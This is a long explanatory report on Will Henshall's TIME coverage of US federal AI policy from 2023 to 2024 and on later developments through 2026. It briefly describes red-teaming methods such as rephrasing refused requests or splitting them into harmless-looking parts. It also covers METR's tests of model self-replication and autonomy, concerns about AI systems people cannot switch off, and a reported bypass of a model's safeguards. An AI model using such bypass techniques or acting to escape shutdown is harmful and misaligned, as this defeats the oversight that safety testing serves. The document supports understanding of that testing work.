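# Will Henshall's TIME reporting on US federal AI policy, 2023–2024

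## Who is Will Henshall, and what did he report about federal AI policy?

Will Henshall is a former journalist who covered artificial intelligence for TIME in 2023 and 2024. In those years the United States government made its first sustained attempt to govern the most capable AI systems. Henshall reported on much of it, including an executive order from President Joe Biden, safety promises that AI companies made to the White House, a new federal body for testing AI models, and a Senate effort to write a broad AI law. TIME's author page, *Will Henshall*, lists him as an editorial fellow covering technology, "with a focus on AI".

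He came to the job from public policy. A short biography from the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, describes him as a master's student at the Harvard Kennedy School who had researched regulatory policy, the geopolitics of technological standards and the harms digital platforms cause. He had also worked for the consulting firm Bain & Company, held a policy fellowship at the Tony Blair Institute and earned a chemistry degree from Oxford.

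In July 2024 he joined Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, as a program associate for AI governance and policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Will Henshall*. He is now a senior program officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects", according to Coefficient Giving's *Will Henshall*. In this field, "short timelines" means the expectation that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years. Within weeks of his last major article on federal policy, he had moved from reporting on the subject to working for an organisation that funds work on it. Readers may want to consider this when assessing his choice of topics and experts.

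Henshall (2024), in *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future*, described AI as "something of a niche topic" in Washington until mid-2023, when the popularity of the chatbot ChatGPT changed that. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, urged members of Congress to regulate AI. Keegan (2023), in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*, noted that surveys showed most Americans also favoured regulation.

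### The articles

TIME lists twenty articles under Henshall's name for the three months from 5 February 2024, six of them on federal AI policy. The others include guides to photographing a solar eclipse, a piece on how much to tip, and an explainer on OpenAI's video generator Sora.

His policy coverage opened on 23 June 2023, when TIME published his article on a proposal by Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate. His main articles on the subject in 2023 were these:

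- 23 June: *Schumer Wants AI to Be Explainable. It's Harder Than It Sounds*, on the difficulty of regulating a technology that specialists themselves do not fully understand.
- 19 September: *How China's New AI Rules Could Affect U.S. Companies*, on the influence that China's approach might have on American lawmakers.
- 17 October: *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China*, on new rules to close loopholes in the export controls of 2022.
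- 25 October: *Federal AI Regulation Draws Nearer*, on the second of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, closed meetings between senators and invited experts.
- 1 November: *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, on practical questions that experts thought the order left open.
- 3 November: *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in Spotlight*, written with Anna Gordon, on China's part in a British summit and the doubts about its cooperation with the United States.
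- 15 December: *3 Major AI Policy Milestones of 2023*, a review of the year that took in the executive order and the European Union's AI Act.

In 2024 TIME published the following, and then the Raimondo profile that closed the series:

- 7 February: *U.S. Announces Director of New AI Safety Body*, on the choice of Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to Biden, to lead the US AI Safety Institute.
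- 21 February: *New Bipartisan AI Task Force Launches*, on the priorities of members of a new group in the House of Representatives.
- 21 March: *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, on the weakness of the tests on which governments and companies rely.
- 27 March: *U.S. Military Spending on AI Surges*, on a report that traced a steep rise in federal AI spending to the Department of Defense.
- 1 April: *U.S., U.K. Will Partner to Safety Test AI*, on a plan for the two countries' testing bodies to share information and exchange staff.
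- 30 April: *Big Tech Dominates AI Lobbying in D.C.*, on the growing sums that companies spent to shape AI policy.
- 6 June: *How Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Became America's Point Woman on AI*, a profile that also ran in the print issue of 24 June.

### How he reported

Most of these articles are short explainers on a recent event. Henshall described what had happened, then reported assessments from named experts at think tanks, universities and law firms. He offered few judgements of his own.

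Henshall wrote *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) two days after the order was signed. In his opening sentence, he called the order "sweeping" and attributed doubts about how it would work to "some experts". One of the people he consulted was Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, according to CSET's notice of the article (2023). Toner also sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she knew the subject both as a policy researcher and as a director of a company that the order would affect.

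Most of the forecasts in Henshall's articles come from the people he quoted, so any errors in them are primarily theirs. His own judgement shows in the subjects he chose and the people he interviewed, and occasionally in a blunt headline such as *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, although editors write the headlines at most magazines.

Some articles rely more on direct access to officials. Henshall spoke to members of the House task force for his piece on it, and he interviewed Raimondo in her office on 21 May 2024 for his profile, *How Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Became America's Point Woman on AI* (2024). She said of AI's sudden rise, "None of it was shocking to me," though Henshall added that the speed of progress over the following year had startled even her. He also used outside experts for the profile, including CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, according to CSET's notice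 of the article.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch of the federal government, and it needs no vote in Congress. The president can use one to direct agencies to write guidance, study a problem, hire specialists or change what they buy and on what terms. The president can also use an order to exercise powers that Congress has already granted by statute, and some of those powers apply to private companies.

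Scientific American contrasted Biden's executive order on AI with two earlier ones, one about the government's own use of the technology and one about federal hiring. The magazine reported that the new order went beyond principles and guidelines, and that a few of its sections required specific action from technology companies as well as agencies.

An executive order cannot make new law. The classic case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills ahead of a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power, and the government had to return the mills. A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

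An executive order also does not bind the next president, who can revoke it with a signature, as President Donald Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025. Regulations that agencies finalise in response to an order are harder to remove, because a new administration must usually publish a proposal and take public comments before repealing them. But agencies often need a year or more to finish a regulation, so an order signed late in a presidential term may produce few of them before the term ends.

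Biden relied on an executive order because Congress could not agree on legislation, according to *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS cited privacy as a precedent, since Congress had passed no general privacy law and California's Consumer Privacy Act had become the largest part of a patchwork of state rules. It also observed that lawmakers remembered their failure to regulate social media and did not want to repeat it with AI.

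### The Defense Production Act

Much of the order's force over companies came from the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry for national security. The act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. The government can also use loans and purchases to expand the supply of goods it needs, and demand information from companies about the state of an industry.

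Presidents have used the act outside wartime. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump administration invoked it to obtain ventilators, and the Biden administration later did so for vaccine supplies. In the AI order, Biden used the act to make companies report on their most powerful models. He did not use it to direct what they built or to require them to obtain a licence before releasing a model.

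### Training compute

The government needed a way to decide which models were powerful enough to report, and the order used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed while a model learns from data. Henshall covered compute and two other inputs, data and algorithms, in *Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, which TIME published on 2 August 2023.

For a language model, a common rule of thumb gives the amount:

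training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer needs for each parameter and each token, about two to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

The larger of the two Llama 3 models that Meta released in April 2024 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The order's reporting threshold was 10^26, about sixteen times as much. A company using 10,000 of the best AI chips of 2023, at a realistic 40% of their top speed, would have needed more than nine months to reach it.

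Compute appeals to governments because a company can estimate it before training starts, and because large amounts of it require expensive chips that are hard to hide. But it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

### Red-teaming and NIST

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy, and computer security specialists later adopted it. With an AI model, testers first choose a danger, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They then try to get the model to provide that help, for instance by rephrasing a request it has refused or splitting the request into parts that look harmless. The developer tries to fix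 the weaknesses they find, and the testers try again.

The result is informative mainly when the testers succeed. If they fail, the model may be safe, or they may have missed an approach that a different team with more time or better tools might find. This is one reason the state of testing mattered so much to the policies Henshall covered.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, became largely responsible for improving such tests. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards to give the country reliable weights and measures. It now also works on cybersecurity and AI, and in January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI systems.

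NIST cannot fine an AI company or keep a model off the market, and companies can generally ignore its guidance unless another body makes it compulsory, for example by writing a NIST standard into government contracts. The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which is partly why Raimondo, who oversaw NIST as commerce secretary, became so important to Henshall's reporting.

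### Timeline, July 2023 to May 2024

- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join them.
- 13 September 2023: Schumer hosts the first AI Insight Forum.
- 17 October 2023: The Commerce Department tightens controls on AI chip exports.
- 24 October 2023: Schumer hosts the second forum.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the executive order.
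- 1 November 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- 6 December 2023: Schumer hosts the last two of the nine forums.
- 7 February 2024: The Commerce Department names Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director.
- 20 February 2024: House leaders announce a bipartisan AI task force.
- 1 April 2024: The United States and the United Kingdom announce their testing partnership.
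- 15 May 2024: Schumer and three other senators publish the Senate roadmap.

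## What did he report about Biden's executive order, and what became of it?

Henshall's main article on the executive order appeared in TIME on 1 November 2023. Much of the 63-page order required agencies to carry out studies or write guidance, which would take months. Henshall concentrated on two parts likely to have an effect sooner. One called for changes to immigration rules for highly skilled workers, some due within 90 days. The other required companies that build the most powerful AI models to report to the government, and most of his article is about what the government could do with those reports.

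### What companies had to report

The duty applied to any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a dual-use foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model capable enough to threaten national security. The company had to keep the government informed of its training plans and the physical and digital security around them. It also had to report who held the model's weights (its parameters), how it protected them from theft, and the results of its red-teaming tests. Until NIST had written guidance on these tests, companies had to report any results they had on a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

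Henshall did not mention that the order separately required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power.

The order set no passing standard for red-teaming and required no licence, but the administration's public descriptions went further. Biden (2023), in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy*, promised to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". Raimondo told CNBC that companies would have to disclose their precautions and let the government "judge whether that's enough". Henshall quoted Raimondo and then pointed out that the order did not specify what would happen if a company reported that its model could be dangerous.

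### The compute threshold

The order left the Commerce Department to define which models were dangerous enough to report. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on military affairs, told Henshall that experts did not know how to do this. Until the department set a definition, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The reporting requirement also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

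Henshall reported that no model had yet reached the main threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, then the most capable public model, with about a fifth of that amount. Scharre had attended a White House briefing where an official said the administration chose the threshold to exclude current models and cover the next generation.

Henshall also cited Epoch AI's finding that the compute used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. Together the two estimates give a date for the first crossing:

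doublings needed = log₂(5) ≈ 2.3

time needed = 2.3 × 6 months ≈ 14 months

Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the trend would have reached the threshold in May 2024. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have crossed it was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released about nine months after that, on 17 February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released ten days later, probably crossed it as well. Training compute still grew at about the expected rate. Epoch AI put Grok 3 at roughly 4 × 10^26 operations, about twenty times its figure for GPT-4, and a twentyfold rise in 23 months means a doubling every five to six months. The official was also right that the threshold would fall between GPT-4 and the next generation of models.

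Scharre called computing power a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities, and later models supported his view. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active per token. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, a thirtieth of the threshold and roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Yet V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on standard tests, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable.

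Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, raised a different problem, warning that companies might aim for the same performance while keeping their compute under the limit, especially if reporting put trade secrets at risk. There is little evidence on whether this happened, because the order lasted less than 15 months and companies have their own reasons to use less compute. At least one developer, xAI, was not deterred. Musk announced in early January 2025, while the order was still in force, that the company had finished the main stage of Grok 3's training. Epoch AI attributed GPT-5's smaller training run to OpenAI's shift of effort to later stages of training, where the returns were better, rather than to any rule.

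The order is no longer in force, but California used its threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2025 law on frontier AI. The law also closed one gap by counting the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning.

### What if a company reported a dangerous model?

Henshall put this question to several experts and got three different answers.

Toner, the CSET researcher, thought it "totally unclear" what would happen if a model failed its safety tests. She thought the order had the more modest aim of helping the government learn more, because a few companies were telling it that they did not understand their own systems and that these might be dangerous.

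Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to step in, perhaps by blocking the model's release or even ordering the company to delete it. He argued that presidents had recently used the Defense Production Act, the law behind the reporting duty, to force companies to produce things, and that they could also use it to force companies to stop production.

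Charles Blanchard, a partner at the law firm Arnold & Porter and a former general counsel of the Air Force, was more doubtful. He considered it "very aggressive" to use the act even to require disclosure, and thought a developer could challenge this in court. He did not expect one to, because nearly all the companies concerned were already working with the government on safety. He thought using the act to take action against an unsafe model "would be a stretch" and more likely to lead to a court challenge.

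Hammond and Blanchard disagreed about how far the act's powers extend beyond its usual purposes. The Commerce Department later based its reporting rule on the section that lets the president collect information about an industry. That section does not let the government take a product off the market. To do what Hammond described, the government would have needed the act's broader powers over production, which presidents had mostly used to increase supplies.

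No developer sued over the reporting duty, as Blanchard had predicted. The larger question did not come up, because no company released a model above the threshold while the order was in force.

### Implementation and revocation

In his December 2023 review of the year for TIME, Henshall described the reaction to the order as "largely favorable". Many commentators praised the administration for responding to a complex and fast-moving technology, but advocates of economic freedom warned that the order was a first step towards overregulation. Henshall wrote that its full effect would take time and depend on how agencies carried it out.

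Kaushik had been optimistic about Biden's order because it had "buy-in from the very top", including the offices of the president, his chief of staff and the vice president. After President Trump signed an AI order in 2019, only the Department of Health and Human Services produced AI policy in line with it. Kaushik blamed a lack of concerted support from senior officials.

The deadlines suggest that he was right. In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, more than a hundred in all. That was the administration's own count, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had checked 13 of the requirements on management and hiring a month earlier and found that agencies had met all of them. Meeting a deadline often meant publishing a draft, though, as some of the main tasks show:

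| Due | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2024 | Commerce to require reports from AI developers and cluster owners | Commerce surveyed companies in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule in September |
| 28 January 2024 | Commerce to propose that cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models | Commerce published a proposal on 29 January but did not finalise it under Biden |
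| 28 March 2024 | The Office of Management and Budget to guide agencies' own use of AI | The office issued the guidance on the due date; the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 |
| 26 July 2024 | NIST to write guidelines on safe development and red-teaming | NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI, but its guidance on the misuse of dual-use models was only a draft |

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it when Biden left office. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they planned, within the next six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a large enough computing cluster. They would also have had to answer the department's follow-up questions. Commerce expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The public could comment until 11 October, less than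 four weeks before the presidential election.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president. The support from the top that Kaushik had valued ended with the change of administration. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI national policy. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, with the aim of suspending or rescinding whatever conflicted with the new policy. Some of the earlier work survived the review. For example, the new guidance on agencies' own use of AI still required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer.

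No new reporting duty for developers replaced the old one. The administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. In December, according to the law firm DWT (2025), Trump signed an order meant to pre-empt or penalise state laws he considered burdensome.

### The order of June 2026

The administration's approach changed in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order on the most capable models.

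The new order had no compute threshold. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and it left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". These tests come close to the direct measure of capability that Scharre had found missing in 2023, but they cover only one kind of danger and outsiders cannot examine them.

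Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. Unlike Biden's order, which required companies to hand over information, Trump's invited them to hand over the model itself. It also barred any reading of its provisions as authority for compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

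### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

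Amazon researchers found and reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous it was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounted the government's case as described by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass could help someone make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and argued that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. The company supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create it through a transparent process based on technical facts.

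Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, also reported that some observers saw the move as political punishment. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had invited the action by advertising how dangerous its technology was.

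The legal basis was an unusual use of export controls. The Commerce Department can notify a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. It can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought this framework was at least plausible on its face, but doubted that it covered people who only use a model over the internet, since the weights never leave the company's servers.

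He wrote before the letter became public. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which appeared after Bloomberg had published the letter, was more sceptical and called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Commerce had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban applied to all foreigners. The department had also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Commerce's best reply may be that foreign companies can "distil" a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay found this unconvincing, because the same rules do not count releasing finished software to a foreigner as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

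Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Although a recent order had disclaimed any approval requirement, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

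### The 2023 dispute in the light of 2026

Hammond expected the government to stop a model that it judged dangerous, and in June 2026 it did. However, it acted under a different law and in response to a report from another company, whereas Hammond had been discussing a developer's own disclosures. The government also did not hold an interagency review beforehand. The official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that the action did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

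The administration had come closer to Hammond's reading of the Defense Production Act in February, during its contract dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the law's ambiguities "cut both ways" and that whether the government could use it this way depended on what it demanded. The Pentagon instead declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, so the dispute did not settle how far the act reaches.

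Blanchard's warning about court challenges was also broadly right. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the export controls, arguing in part that using a model remotely is not an export. Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, even while it fought the supply-chain designation in court. Its response to the directive fits Blanchard's view that AI companies that work closely with the government are reluctant to sue it.

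Toner's remark that the White House was "putting the ball in Congress's court" has held up best. Congress had still not defined when the government may block a model, so the administration decided case by case. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, and in July officials cleared a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, argued that OpenAI had agreed knowing what had just happened to Anthropic, and that the rules in Biden's order were small by comparison. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the centre-right think tank where Hammond worked in 2023, also described the June order as an involuntary licensing system in practice.

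The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

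## What did he report about voluntary commitments and government safety testing, and did they last?

Three months before Biden signed the executive order, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, which faced no legal penalty for breaking them. None of Henshall's main policy articles was about these commitments. He mentioned them briefly in October 2023 and again in March 2024, when he noted that 15 companies had promised to test new models for the ability to copy themselves. He wrote far more about the government's own plans for testing and about whether anyone could yet test a model's safety reliably.

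### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. Four of the eight commitments concerned the following:

- Testing: companies would have their own staff and outsiders red-team new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
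- Security: they would protect unreleased model weights, guard against theft by insiders and limit which employees had access.
- Information sharing: they would tell governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
- Watermarking: they would develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated sound and images, so that people could recognise them.

The companies also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

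The July text covered only models more powerful overall than every model already released, GPT-4 included, so a company behind the leaders could launch a new model that the text did not cover. The September text narrowed this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. Companies said they would keep to the commitments, which Trump's revocation of the executive order did not cancel, until regulation on the same issues came into force.

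### How well the companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They accepted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

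| Signed | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The average score was 53%. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which does not fit the individual scores it describes. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every danger on the White House's list.

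These scores depend as much on what companies disclosed as on what they did. A company could keep a promise privately and still score zero, though only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything. Companies also have some reason not to reveal how they protect their model weights. Other scores were probably too high. Watermarking averaged 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so met most of the indicators without doing anything. The average was 84% among the eight that did make them.

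Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed the companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had commercial reasons to do so anyway. The researchers attributed much of this uncertainty to the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them. They suggested that future agreements should require each company to publish what it had done, perhaps six months after signing.

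Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored at all for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The new institute became the main subject of Henshall's reporting on testing.

### The US AI Safety Institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, during the British government's AI Safety Summit. Britain announced its own institute the next day. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety.

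On 7 February 2024, Henshall reported in TIME that Elizabeth Kelly would be the American institute's first director. An administration official told him Kelly had worked on the executive order from the beginning. Elham Tabassi, a senior official at NIST, became chief technology officer and took charge of the technical work. Henshall wrote that the institute was meant to develop safety tests for regulators to use. Its mandate also included writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing research, but Kelly said the tasks the order had given NIST would come first.

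Raimondo soon added more leaders, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, Kelly compared her task to building a "nimble startup" inside the government.

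The US institute was new and had little money. Henshall reported in TIME on 1 April that the United States had so far committed $10 million to it, while Britain had committed £100 million, or about $125 million, to its own institute. He added that NIST had long been underfunded. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, rejected his suggestion that the United States was not doing its share. She said the figure left out expertise elsewhere in the American government. But she described the British institute as "up and running" and said the Americans could rely on it while they set up theirs.

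Henshall was reporting on an agreement that Donelan and Raimondo had just signed. The two institutes would develop a common approach to testing, using the same methods and underlying infrastructure. They would share information, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. Donelan expected the partnership to grow into a network of institutes. Raimondo announced a plan for such a network on 21 May, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

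Henshall interviewed Raimondo for his profile the same day and considered her "ahead of the curve" on AI. However, neither she nor Kelly could make a company submit a model for testing. In an interview carried by Boise State Public Radio (2024) that week, the journalist Ari Shapiro observed that the institute's stated aims did not include enforcement. Raimondo answered that Congress needed to act.

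### "Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI"

In *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, published in TIME on 21 March 2024, Henshall examined how far researchers were from having tests that worked, which even a regulator with full legal powers would have needed. Governments and companies both planned to rely on testing, but he found that nobody developing the tests claimed they were airtight.

Much of the article is about Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley with 20 employees. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years at OpenAI, and it was originally part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government had all worked with it.

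METR first studied whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, buying computing power and using it to run more copies. It later broadened its work to study whether models could carry out complex tasks without supervision. Barnes said METR chose this focus because the tests needed less specialised expertise than those for biological weapons, and because she was particularly worried about a system that people could not simply turn off.

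The researchers tried to get the best performance they could from each model. They searched for the most effective prompts, supplied tools that would help with the task, and trained the model further on the skills it would need, such as searching through large numbers of files. If the model still came nowhere near succeeding, METR could be fairly confident that neither it nor a slightly stronger version would complete the task on its own after release.

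That reasoning depends on models falling far short of dangerous capabilities, as they did in early 2024. Barnes and her team believed that no model on the market could replicate itself, though she thought it hard to be confident that none would within five years. She expected METR to become less sure of its assessments as models improved.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Henshall "The evals are not ready" and questioned whether the tests would be good enough within the following year. Tabassi, at the US AI Safety Institute, acknowledged that the field still lacked a systematic way to evaluate models. Tejal Patwardhan, who worked on OpenAI's safety tests, was more hopeful and spoke of "promising signals", but said the work was at an early stage.

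Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, went further: he thought governments should not build policy on such early science, and warned that METR might help companies justify dangerous work by making it look safe. Barnes agreed that it would be best to stop building larger models until people understood the risks better. But she argued that without such a pause, a flawed testing plan that a company published and could improve was better than none.

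Leahy also questioned METR's independence, because Barnes had worked at OpenAI and companies could withdraw access from an evaluator that criticized them. METR required its staff to sell any financial interests in the companies whose systems they tested, but this did not prevent companies from withdrawing access. Barnes wanted the government to make developers open their models to outside evaluators. Painter considered METR's work with companies a research collaboration rather than external oversight.

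Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, argued that the focus on testing had drawn attention away from laws and international cooperation. He wanted companies to be liable for damage their models caused. Barnes largely agreed that testing should not be the only work on AI safety.

By late 2026 evaluators could measure some dangerous abilities much more clearly. In December the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. Evaluators were less sure how to tell whether a model would misuse such abilities on its own. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their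 developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". As when Barnes spoke to Henshall, METR's confidence came largely from what models could not do, which becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

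The US AI Safety Institute began to get the access that Barnes wanted for evaluators, though only with the companies' consent. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks.

The American and British institutes had planned in April to run an exercise on a model already on the market, but they then went further and tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. The institutes published their findings in November and December 2024, in each case after the model's release, and neither institute could have delayed a release. Still, within about a year of the American institute's creation, its public employees had tested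 leading models, as Harris and Sunak had promised.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that month on staff losses at the Commerce Department. A former senior department official told Axios that the administration's dislike of the word "safety" might do little harm at first but would become dangerous if the government could see less of what the most powerful models could do.

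On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems secure. CAISI remained part of NIST, which described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

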